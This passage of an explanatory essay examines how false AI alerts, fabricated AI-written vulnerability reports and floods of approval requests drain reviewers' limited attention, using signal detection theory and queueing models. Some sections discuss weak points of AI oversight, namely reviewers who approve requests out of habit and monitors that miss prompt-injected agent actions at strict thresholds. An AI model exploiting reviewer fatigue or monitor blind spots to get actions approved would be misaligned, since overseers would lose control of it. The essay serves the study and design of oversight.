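# How Wrong AI Alerts and Advice Draw Human Attention Away from Real Risks

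## What a wrong alert costs the person who checks it

Many of the warnings that people check at work now come from AI. Software flags brain scans for radiologists, suspicious activity for security analysts and risky commands for the people who supervise AI coding agents, and large language models write entire reports about supposed flaws in other people's programs. Some of these warnings are wrong. Even when a wrong warning does no direct damage, checking it takes time that the person could have spent on a real danger.

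Suppose a small team of volunteer programmers receives two reports on the same morning. One, written by a language model, describes a serious security hole that does not exist. It includes a clear explanation, steps for reproducing the fault and output from a debugging tool. The other is a short, correct report from a user who ran into something odd. The team starts with the first because it looks more serious. Two people build a test system, follow the steps, see nothing go wrong and wonder whether they made a mistake. By evening they find that the report describes a function their code does not contain. They have other jobs, so the correct report waits until the weekend. The curl project received a report in May 2025 that also described a function missing from its code, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

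That scene is invented, but the workload is realistic. The volunteers behind Log4j, a widely used component that records what a program does, received 32 security reports between July 2024 and November 2025, three of which led to published vulnerabilities. Then 50 arrived in three months. One of the volunteers, ppkarwasz, estimated in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* that perhaps one in twenty described even a minor real problem. Security reports get the highest priority, so public work on the project slowed. The chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a single report takes two to eight hours of unplanned work.

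### Counting right and wrong alerts

An AI advisor is an AI system that produces an output (an alert, score, report or recommendation) for a person, called the reviewer, to act on or check. Many AI advisors score each case and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Passing a case from the automated system to a reviewer is called an escalation.

Every case has one of four outcomes. An alert about a real danger is a hit, and an alert about something harmless is a false alarm, or false positive. A real danger with no alert is a miss, or false negative, and something harmless with no alert is a correct rejection. The invented counts below describe an advisor that raises an alert on 90 percent of dangerous cases and 1 percent of harmless ones.

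| | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,089 |
| No alert | 10 misses | 98,901 correct rejections | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

People easily confuse two percentages in such a table. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 999 of 99,900, or 1 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1 percent false-positive rate for a product whose alerts are wrong eleven times out of twelve. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of drug-safety systems, therefore recommends that developers publish both figures and the number of false alerts they expect.

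The gap comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, which is 0.1 percent here. If it were 1 percent and the advisor stayed the same, nearly half the alerts would be real. Volume matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a 1 percent false-positive rate yields 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Computer security is an extreme case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from one security operations center, the office that watches an organization's networks. It received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts each day, and 0.01 percent of them corresponded to true attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched the activity that a detection rule described, but the activity had an innocent business explanation, so the analyst still had a false alarm to clear.

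Whether false alarms reduce safety depends on the attention budget, the amount of careful checking that the available reviewers can do in a given time. If each alert in the table takes fifteen minutes to check, all 1,089 take about 272 hours, of which 250 go to false alarms. A team with 300 hours can check every alert, so it finds all 90 real dangers, and the false alarms use up only wages and patience. A team with 100 hours can check 400 alerts and, if it takes them in order of arrival, will reach about 33 of the real dangers. The opportunity cost of a false alarm is the value of the best other use of the time spent on it. That value can be close to nothing on a quiet day and very large on a busy one, so a count of false alarms is not enough by itself to work out how much they reduce safety.

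### Four ways of diverting attention

The most obvious loss is the time a reviewer spends disproving the alert. Some false alarms can be dismissed at a glance, but others take a day, partly because it is harder to disprove a flaw than to confirm one. One working demonstration confirms a flaw, whereas a failed demonstration may only mean that the reviewer set up the test badly. The time multiplies when several people check each report. At curl, three or four people each spend from half an hour to three hours on a report, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* also describes AI-written vulnerability reports as long as blog posts, and their length means that maintainers (the programmers who look after a project) take longer to judge whether the flaw is real.

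A wrong alert can also delay cases that the reviewer has not opened yet. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modeled a radiologist who reads brain scans while software moves scans with suspected blocked arteries to the front of the queue. In their simplest scenario, no software looks for subdural hemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, so patients with that condition wait longer. In a moderately busy clinic, the time saved for patients with blocked arteries peaked at a false-positive rate of about 20 percent, when patients with bleeds waited less than 15 extra minutes on average. As false alarms increased further, the time saved shrank and the extra wait grew to about 50 minutes. A correct alert also delays the patients behind it, but it helps at least one patient. Delays in practice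 may be shorter than 50 minutes, because the model has a single radiologist, which shows the largest possible effects, and the devices that US regulators have cleared for blocked arteries average a false-positive rate of about 9 percent.

Wrong alerts also lower trust in later ones. After many false alerts, people may respond to true ones more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A programmer who sorts 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, admits in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) that he would now rather push back too hard than let another false positive through. Anyone who sends him a genuine report has to overcome that resistance. At Log4j, ppkarwasz proposed sorting reports quickly into serious and questionable, and letting the questionable ones wait weeks or months if necessary. Experiments with simpler warnings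 have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews simulator studies in which false collision warnings made drivers comply less, but also studies that found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

Distrust of alerts can become permanent when people write it into the software. After repeated false alarms, security analysts often add an exclusion, which stops a detection rule from raising an alert in certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules, and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions are still in force three years after being added. An attacker with no special privileges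 could exploit 64.1 percent of the exclusions that refer to a file's location or name by choosing a suitable filename. A false alarm can therefore lead to a missed attack years later. The study examined the text of the rules rather than break-ins, so it doesn't show how many attacks have gone undetected because of exclusions.

Finally, a wrong alert can misdirect a search. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a letter T among Ls on a background resembling breast tissue. For one group, whenever a T was present, a red circle marked it three times out of four and marked an L the rest of the time. When the circle was on an L, these people found the T in 42 percent of trials, against 63 percent for people who saw no circles. Another group, whose circles were usually wrong, found the T 62 percent of the time in the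 same situation. Wrong circles therefore did substantial harm only when the circles were reliable enough to be worth following. Those reliable circles still helped overall, raising detection from 63 to 78 percent.

### When reviewers accept the wrong output

Disproving a false alarm takes a reviewer time but leaves them with the right answer. Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI advisor's output without adequate checking, is a different failure because it saves time but may lead the reviewer to act on a wrong answer. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that separates omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert, from commission errors, in which they follow bad advice.

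Wrong alerts can greatly increase errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 percent. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated historical intensive-care cases. With the most misleading AI predictions, they did 96 to 120 percent worse than without AI. Follow-up analysis suggested that this was because they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, not because they were lazy. Some findings are hard to classify as either diverted attention or over-reliance. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed many cancers on mammograms when the computer marked the wrong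 spot, much as Moher's participants missed the T. Kunar attributes this to their relying on the marks instead of their own judgment.

Constant false alarms can lead reviewers to over-rely on AI, because they become less careful as alerts or approval requests pile up. This is called alert fatigue. AI coding agents, which do multi-step programming work on their own, often stop to ask permission before they act, and most of these requests are harmless. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity named the same problem as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

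*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that escalates five actions a day to its reviewer and one that escalates five hundred. The second is less safe than most people would guess, because by the three-hundredth harmless request its reviewer is clicking Approve out of habit and lets the one malicious action through. Turan's results come from a simulation that assumes reviewers tire in this way, so they don't test that assumption on people.

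Fatigue can lead people to ignore alerts or to approve requests without checking them, depending on which response is easiest. A tired nurse silences a monitor, and a tired programmer presses Approve. Each gives the response that was right nearly every time before. High accuracy doesn't solve this problem, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people monitored highly reliable systems less carefully.

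### The three links in the claim

The claim that wrong AI output costs safety by diverting attention is true only if three things hold:

1. Wrong outputs take up reviewers' attention.
2. That attention comes out of something else the reviewers would have done.
3. The something else would have prevented harm.

The Log4j record supports some of these claims better than others. Fifty reports in three months, most of them worthless, clearly took up attention, and the reported slowdown in public work is decent evidence that other tasks got less of it. As for harm, ppkarwasz said explicitly that the backlog did not mean dozens of serious vulnerabilities were awaiting disclosure.

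Each kind of study covers a different part of this chain. Mathematical models can show how delay or fatigue follows from limited attention, but they have to assume how much attention is available. Laboratory experiments are good at establishing cause because the researcher decides who sees false alarms, but the harm they measure is usually a missed letter on a screen. Records kept by people who receive machine-made reports, and by AI developers who monitor their own systems, include the number of alerts and sometimes the hours spent on them, but seldom show what the reviewers would otherwise have done. Cost estimates price those hours but have the same gap. Hospital trials can follow patients and measure harm, although serious injuries may be too rare for a trial to detect a change. A natural experiment, such as a city installing a warning system in some districts before others, could in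 principle trace the whole chain if the records cover both the false alarms and the emergencies where help was delayed. Written rules show only whether regulators planned for reviewers running out of time.

### What carries over from older alarms

Much of the experimental evidence concerns simple devices, such as beeping monitors, dashboard lights and circles on an image. It is relevant to AI because the people who receive the alerts have not changed, and because base rates affect the share of alerts that are false for any detector. Moher and colleagues defend their artificial task on similar grounds, arguing that radiologists search images with the same mental processes as everyone else.

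Laboratory experiments tend to make danger common. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of the products that participants inspected were faulty, and 90 percent of the better alarm system's warnings were correct. If only one product in a thousand were faulty, a system with the same hit and false-positive rates would be correct in fewer than 1 percent of its warnings. People who learn to trust the system in the experiment may behave quite differently when faults are that rare.

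Fluent AI prose can be harder to check than a beep. A beep signals one thing, and a nurse can often check it by looking at the patient. A written report comes with an argument, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. They also note that long text or code often has no single correct answer to check against, so it can be hard to tell a false alarm from a debatable one. Persuasive text may also slow people down while encouraging over-reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions made people slower to decide and more inclined to follow the AI, and their decisions were on average no more accurate.

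A simple alarm also has a threshold that somebody sets, and its users can learn roughly how often it is wrong, but a language model's false-positive rate can change with the material it is given. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other AI systems' work. When the models saw only the finished work, they wrongly flagged 39 percent of correct items and missed 1.4 percent of flawed ones. When they also saw a detailed record of how the work was done, they missed no flawed items but wrongly flagged 60 percent of correct ones. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

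## Signal detection theory when checking capacity is limited

Whether a team is better off with a monitor that raises fifteen false alarms to avoid one miss depends on how rare real dangers are, how much harm a miss does and how many alerts the team has time to check. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, provides a way to calculate the best alert threshold and the expected number of dangers found from those quantities. It bears mainly on the third link in the claim, whether the diverted attention would have prevented harm. Anyone who uses it has to assume the first two links, that each alert takes up a check and that checks are limited.

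### Overlapping scores

High pressure inside the eye is an uncertain sign of glaucoma. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an illustration in which healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 therefore indicates disease, but a reading of 25 could come from either a healthy or a diseased eye. A doctor who has to answer yes or no picks a cutoff, say 30, and treats every eye at or above it as diseased. Because the two ranges overlap, every cutoff produces errors, and lowering it catches more glaucoma but also sends more healthy people for treatment.

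An AI advisor's scores overlap in the same way. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of harmless and dangerous cases follow two bell-shaped (normal) curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centers, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the scores can't separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. The overlap shrinks as d′ grows.

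Nobody has to see the curves to estimate d′. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the usual formula, in which z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example that shows why d′ is better than counting correct answers. Two people study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from 25 new ones. One recognizes 84 percent of the old faces and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for old. For the other, the figures are 98 percent and 50 percent. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84 percent of the time and the second 74 percent, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says "old" more readily.

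The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where no case raises an alert, to the top right, where every case does. The two people in Wixted's example are at different points on almost the same curve. Changing the threshold only moves a detector along its curve, and better evidence is needed to reach a curve that bows closer to the top left corner.

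### The best threshold when checks are unlimited

Each score has a likelihood ratio: how many times more often it comes from a dangerous case than from a harmless one. If p is the base rate and each C is the cost of one of the four outcomes, the cheapest policy is to raise an alert whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(C false alarm − C correct rejection) ÷ (C miss − C hit)]

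The first bracket makes the threshold stricter when dangers are rare, and the second makes it more lenient when misses do more harm. An appendix published by the US National Academies derives the same rule with calculus and shows that β* is the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. At that point, lowering the threshold slightly would reduce the expected harm from misses by as much as it would increase the expected harm from false alarms.

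Swets and colleagues give a breast-cancer example. A radiologist who orders further tests when the probability of cancer is above 5 percent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. A cutoff of 2 percent might catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. If 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, the lower cutoff would cause about 400 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it caught. Once someone has decided how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless test, they can use the formula to work out whether the lower cutoff is worthwhile, but the formula doesn't include the number of radiologists.

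### Why rare dangers make most alerts false

Positive predictive value follows from Bayes' rule. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-positive rate,

positive predictive value = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

The top line is the share of all cases that are dangerous and raise an alert, and the bottom line is the share that raise an alert for any reason. When dangers are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so half the alerts are real only if F is about p times H. If one case in 100,000 is dangerous, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half its alerts to be real, even with a perfect hit rate.

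Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make the base rate 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2 percent would be real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. With a more realistic hit rate of 70 percent, the two-thirds share falls to 58 percent. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found that anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behavior, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the required rate.

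Axelsson's numbers make his argument mostly one about trust, although it is often read as one about workload. He grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day, which he had set as the most the site's security officer could handle. An officer who checked them all would find both intrusions. But Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about the alarms, and he admitted that nobody had tested this in computer security. He relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, in which most operators seemed to stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Base rates alone therefore show only that most alerts will be false. The conclusion that dangers go unfound also requires that reviewers either stop believing the alerts or run out of time.

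### A worked example with 200 checks a day

Suppose that a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A monitor with a d′ of 2 scores every action. One reviewer, who never makes a mistake, can check 200. Without the monitor, 200 checks at random would find 0.2 dangers a day, or one every five days. (All these figures are averages over many days.)

With the threshold set for a 10 percent false-positive rate, the monitor catches 76 percent of the dangers. It produces 999 false alarms and 7.6 hits, or about 1,007 alerts. The reviewer has time to read a fifth of them and, taking them in no particular order, finds 1.5 dangers. The other 6.1 dangers that the monitor caught are in alerts the reviewer never reads.

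A stricter threshold, with a 1 percent false-positive rate, produces about 104 alerts. The reviewer checks them all and finds 3.7 dangers. The monitor misses more dangers than before, but the monitor and reviewer together find more than twice as many. This threshold is still too strict, because it leaves nearly half the reviewer's day free. The best setting produces exactly 200 alerts, at a false-positive rate of about 1.95 percent, and the reviewer finds 4.7 dangers.

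| False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Dangers among them | Share of alerts that are real | Found by 200 checks in random order | Found by checking the 200 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,007 | 7.6 | 0.8% | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 1.95% | 200 | 4.7 | 2.4% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 104 | 3.7 | 3.6% | 3.7 (all alerts checked) | 4.7 |

The number of checks spent on false alarms is a poor guide to how many dangers the reviewer misses. At the worst setting in the table, more than 198 of the reviewer's 200 checks go to false alarms, compared with 195 at the best setting. The wasted time is almost the same, but the reviewer finds three times as many dangers at the best setting.

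### Ranking instead of thresholds

The last column of the table is the same in every row because a reviewer who can see the scores doesn't need the threshold. They start with the highest score and work down until the day ends. At the 1 percent setting, they check all the alerts and then continue to actions that raised none. At the 10 percent setting, the 800 or so surplus alerts do no harm because the reviewer never reaches them. In this model, the drop from 4.7 to 1.5 comes from checking alerts in random order, and sorting them by score prevents it.

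The scores don't need to be accurate as probabilities, because *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of reviews, only their order matters. A monitor that doubles every score, or squares every positive one, sends the same 200 cases to the reviewer. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) reported experimental evidence that alarms showing how likely they are to be real can improve how people divide their attention between tasks.

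Ranking cases by risk isn't always best. If software acts by itself on every case that nobody checks, reviewers may do more good by checking doubtful cases than alarming ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that, to get as many decisions right as possible, reviewers should take the cases whose probability is closest to 50 percent, where an automatic decision is most likely to be wrong. In the example, this picks almost the same 200 actions as ranking by risk, because dangers are so rare that hardly any action reaches 50 percent. The choice of ranking matters more when reviewers can't fix some of the errors. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 5 percent of a language model's answers for review, by risk and by the expected benefit of review. Both were equally good at picking out wrong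 answers, but a measure of the error remaining after review was 0.989 when ranking by risk and 0.903 when ranking by expected benefit.

Ranking also doesn't help a reviewer who is too tired to read the top case properly or who has stopped believing the monitor. It needs a usable score too, and the vulnerability reports sent to volunteer programmers have none. Somebody has to read each report to place it in the queue, and that reading is much of the work. For such reports, the random-order column may be more accurate than the sorted one.

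### The price of one check

The reviewer's problem can be written as a maximization. Choose the threshold that gives

the largest 10H, subject to 10H + 9,990F ≤ 200

where 10H is the number of dangers among the alerts and the left side of the limit is the number of alerts. Without the limit the answer would be trivial. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that a system which selects every item for review misses nothing, which is why its mathematics has to include the burden on reviewers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) holds the false-alarm rate fixed for the same reason.

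The standard method for such problems, due to the mathematician Lagrange, replaces the limit with a charge. Subtract λ for every check used, then find the threshold that maximizes what remains:

10H − λ(10H + 9,990F − 200)

The multiplier λ is a penalty on each check, measured in dangers, and it has to be just high enough that the reviewer uses 200 checks and no more. At that level it equals the probability that a case exactly at the threshold is dangerous. In the example λ is 0.0083, so a 201st check each day would find a danger about once in 120 days. The average yield of the first 200 checks is much higher, at one danger for every 42 checks, because they go to the cases most likely to be dangerous.

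The company would set the same threshold if it ignored the capacity limit and treated a false alarm as 1/119 as bad as a miss in the formula for β*. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves a similar equivalence between a limit and a penalty for a different scarce resource, the capacity to handle follow-up requests when a language model refuses questions it could have answered.

One measure of a false alarm's harm is the number of real dangers the reviewer misses while handling it. Suppose that 100 worthless reports without scores arrive in a day, and each takes as long as one check. If the reviewer drops the 100 lowest-ranked actions to make time, the number of dangers found that day falls from 4.7 to 3.7. If the reviewer drops 100 of the 200 actions at random, it falls to 2.4. The same interruption can therefore cause more than twice as many missed dangers in a badly organized team. If one report takes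 the whole day, the reviewer misses all 4.7.

A false alarm does less harm when checking capacity is larger, because the check it uses up would have been less likely to find a danger. With 1,007 checks a day, one more check would have about a 1 in 570 chance of finding one. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a related rule for people who check AI-written drafts. They should spend time on a draft only if its risk exceeds a threshold that depends on how much their attention is worth elsewhere, and when it is worth more, they should check every draft less. Queueing models address how that value changes as work piles up.

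### A machine detector followed by a human one

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied people on flight decks and in factories and control rooms who wait for an automatic alarm and then examine the data themselves. They modeled the machine and the person as two detectors in series, receiving noisy, partly correlated signals. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the machine its best balance of hits and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods showed that the machine and person together could perform much better if designers chose the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

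In the example of 10,000 actions, the threshold that is best for the monitor alone is far too low when a reviewer must confirm each block. Suppose first that the monitor blocks actions by itself, and that blocking a harmless action is 1/999 as bad as missing a dangerous one. The formula then puts the threshold midway between the two curves, where the monitor stops 8.4 dangerous actions a day and blocks about 1,585 harmless ones. Now suppose that an action goes ahead unless the reviewer confirms the block. The reviewer can check only 200 of the roughly 1,593 alerts each day, and if they check them in random order, the pair stops only 1.1 dangerous actions.

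The best threshold for a monitor working alone can also be too strict for one working with a reviewer. Suppose blocking a harmless action does a tenth as much harm as missing a danger, perhaps because the agents run a factory. A monitor working alone should then raise only about six alerts a day, one of them for a real danger. If a reviewer can cancel false alarms before they do damage, the monitor can use a lower threshold. At 200 alerts a day, the monitor and reviewer together stop 4.7 dangers. In both cases the monitor's d′ is unchanged. Adding a reviewer changes the best threshold because the harm from a false alarm depends on whether it blocks an action or uses up a check.

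Turan had the same problem with a language model that guarded a coding agent. He weighted the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Before he limited how much the reviewer could check, he found that the policy with the lowest weighted error was to escalate almost everything.

Real reviewers also have their own evidence, so an alert should change how much of it they require. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the ideal adjustment for a person and a machine that each have a d′ of 1. Together they can reach about 1.3. With a machine at 0.5, the person's best result is 1.08, barely better than working alone, and with a machine at 2, the pair reaches 2.06, barely better than the machine. These are upper limits because Meyer and Kuchar assume independent errors, and in practice the person and the machine often use the same data. The pair can also do worse than its better member if the person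 trusts a weak machine too much or keeps overruling a strong one. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give worthless alerts too much weight and good ones too little.

Stricter alarms do not always make the human and alarm safer together. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe interpret Sorkin and Woods as showing that a human with an alarm outperforms a human alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiment, student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching for other aircraft on a collision course. When the alarm gave four false alerts for every miss instead of one, the pilots complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. However, more than half of the approaching aircraft were real conflicts, so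 even the false-alarm-prone version was right in 42 of its 58 alerts. The experiment did not test anything close to a monitor whose alerts are right 2 percent of the time.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The example's figures depend on the extreme right-hand edge of the curve for harmless actions, where data are thinnest. A d′ of 2 implies that a randomly chosen dangerous action outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 92 percent of the time. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor with the same 92 percent record. It reads a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in data the agent reads. If its scores followed the bell curves, the monitor would catch 64 percent of dangers at a 5 percent false-positive rate. At a threshold chosen for a 5 percent limit, it caught none of the 38 dangerous cases.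 The comparison is rough, since Gao's limit applied to sets of ten attempts at a task, not single actions, and he considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. But it shows that a monitor can rank actions well on average and still rank them poorly at the top of the list, which is the only part a busy reviewer sees.

A monitor's false alarm rate can also be higher on new cases than the rate it was set to allow. Two other monitors in the same test, set to allow 10 percent false alarms, produced 18.7 and 20.0 percent on new cases. In the worked example, a rise to 20 percent would double the alerts to about 2,000 and cut the number of dangers found by checking them in random order from 1.5 to 0.9. The rate also depends on whether false alarms are counted per step or per task. Gao calculates that if each step has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless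 task with ten steps has a 40 percent chance of at least one.

The calculation requires a correct answer about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and asked each to label 125 difficult actions. Their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Real people may disagree more or less than this, but when two reviewers disagree about whether an action is dangerous, an alert about it counts as a hit for one and a false alarm for the other.

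The limit of 200 checks isn't fixed either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes capacity as an inequality, in which the number of outputs times the time each review needs cannot exceed the reviewer time available. It cites patent offices, where examiners search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones when promotion leaves them fewer hours per application. A reviewer with 1,007 alerts may therefore skim all of them instead of checking 200 properly. Whether that is better or worse depends on how fast accuracy falls with speed, which the theory does not predict.

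Most importantly, the theory's inputs, including the number of dangers, have to come from elsewhere. The company can't estimate that number from alerts alone, because a missed danger raises no alert. It would have to check actions at random, and if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer would need to use the entire checking budget for 50 days to find about ten dangers. The theory also covers only dangers found, not injuries or break-ins prevented.

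## Models of reviewers who queue, tire or lose interest

In the worked example, a danger found at closing time counts as much as one found at nine in the morning, and the reviewer's 200th check is as accurate as the first. In practice, cases can get worse while they wait, and reviewers get tired or bored. Queueing models calculate how long cases wait, fatigue models let accuracy fall as the number of checks grows, and economic models represent whether a reviewer has any reason to check carefully. Queueing and fatigue models are relevant to the second link in the claim because they calculate how much attention a false alarm takes from other cases. Economic models describe attention that is lost without going to anything else.

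### How a false alarm delays a patient the software missed

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first software that looks for signs of an urgent condition, in this case stroke, and alerts radiologists so that they read suspicious scans sooner. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how long patients wait with and without such software.

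In their simplest model, scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them all. Suppose a scan takes 10 minutes to read on average and the radiologist is busy 80 percent of the time. Without the software, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, and the average wait is

(busy share × reading time) ÷ (1 − busy share) = (0.8 × 10) ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes

Now suppose the radiologist has software with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 12 percent, and one patient in ten has the disease. Of every 1,000 scans, the software flags 95 of the 100 from patients with the disease, misses the other 5, and wrongly flags 108 from healthy patients. The radiologist reads flagged scans first and interrupts the reading of an unflagged scan when a flagged one arrives.

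The scan of one of the five missed patients joins the unflagged queue. While it waits, a healthy patient's scan arrives and the software flags it by mistake. The radiologist reads that scan before hers, even though it arrived later, and takes ten minutes on average to do so. If another flagged scan arrives during those ten minutes, it goes ahead of hers too. Her average wait is about 50 minutes instead of 40. Correct alerts account for about four of the ten extra minutes and false alarms for about six.

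Flagged patients wait only about two minutes. The average for everyone with the disease is

(hit rate × flagged wait) + (miss rate × unflagged wait) = (0.95 × 1.9) + (0.05 × 49.7) = 4.3 minutes

The software therefore saves patients with the disease about 36 minutes on average, even though most of its alerts are false.

Changing the order of a queue doesn't shorten it. If healthy and diseased scans take equally long to read, the average wait over all patients stays at 40 minutes, so every minute that flagged patients gain comes from unflagged ones. The equations then simplify to

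time saved = 40 × (1 − base rate) × (hit rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans)

Patients with the disease wait less on average whenever the hit rate is higher than the false-positive rate, which is true of any software that does better than chance. With a false-positive rate of 50 percent, they would still save about 29 minutes on average, but a patient the software missed would wait 79 minutes, nearly twice as long as without it.

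The software's effect depends heavily on how busy the clinic is. If the radiologist is busy only 30 percent of the time, everyone waits about four minutes without the software. Using it then saves a little over three minutes and delays missed patients by less than one minute.

Thompson and colleagues also estimated the harm from delays, using clinical research in which 3.9 percent more stroke patients ended up less disabled for every 15 minutes that treatment came sooner. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would leave two or three in every hundred missed patients more disabled. This estimate of the third link is rough because it assumes that a late reading delays treatment by the same amount and that harm rises in proportion to the delay.

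*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with hospital records of 11,252 chest scans of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs, taken before and after the hospital introduced triage software. During working hours, the average time to a report for patients with clots fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. The margin of error for that drop was about 6 to 39 minutes, and the model had predicted a drop of 29.6. On nights, weekends and holidays, when scans arrived more slowly, the time fell by 2.8 minutes, too little to distinguish from chance, and the model had predicted 2.1.

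The model therefore correctly predicted when triage saves time. The comparison provides much less evidence about the harm from false alarms. The software examined only a few percent of the scans in the radiologists' queue, so its false alarms were too rare to delay anyone much. The researchers also averaged over all patients with clots instead of following those with missed clots separately.

### When false alarms add work

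Triage software is a mild case because the radiologist has to read every scan anyway, so a false alarm changes only the order. A false vulnerability report or a needless approval request creates extra work, which can be much worse. Suppose real work keeps a reviewer busy 80 percent of the time, with ten-minute jobs. The formula for the average wait then gives 40 minutes. If false alarms add four hours of work to a 40-hour week, the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time and the wait rises to 90 minutes. Two more hours of false alarms raise the busy share to 95 percent and the wait to 190 minutes. Once work arrives faster than the reviewer can do it, the queue grows without limit and some cases are never checked.

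### Sharing cases among people with limited time

A team can also avoid overload by choosing which cases go to people. In an approach called learning to defer, researchers train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Early versions usually ignored workload, so if one expert was better than the software and all the other experts, their best policy was to send that expert every case.

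Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added a limit for each person. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely the software and each expert are to get a particular case wrong. It then assigns the cases so as to minimize

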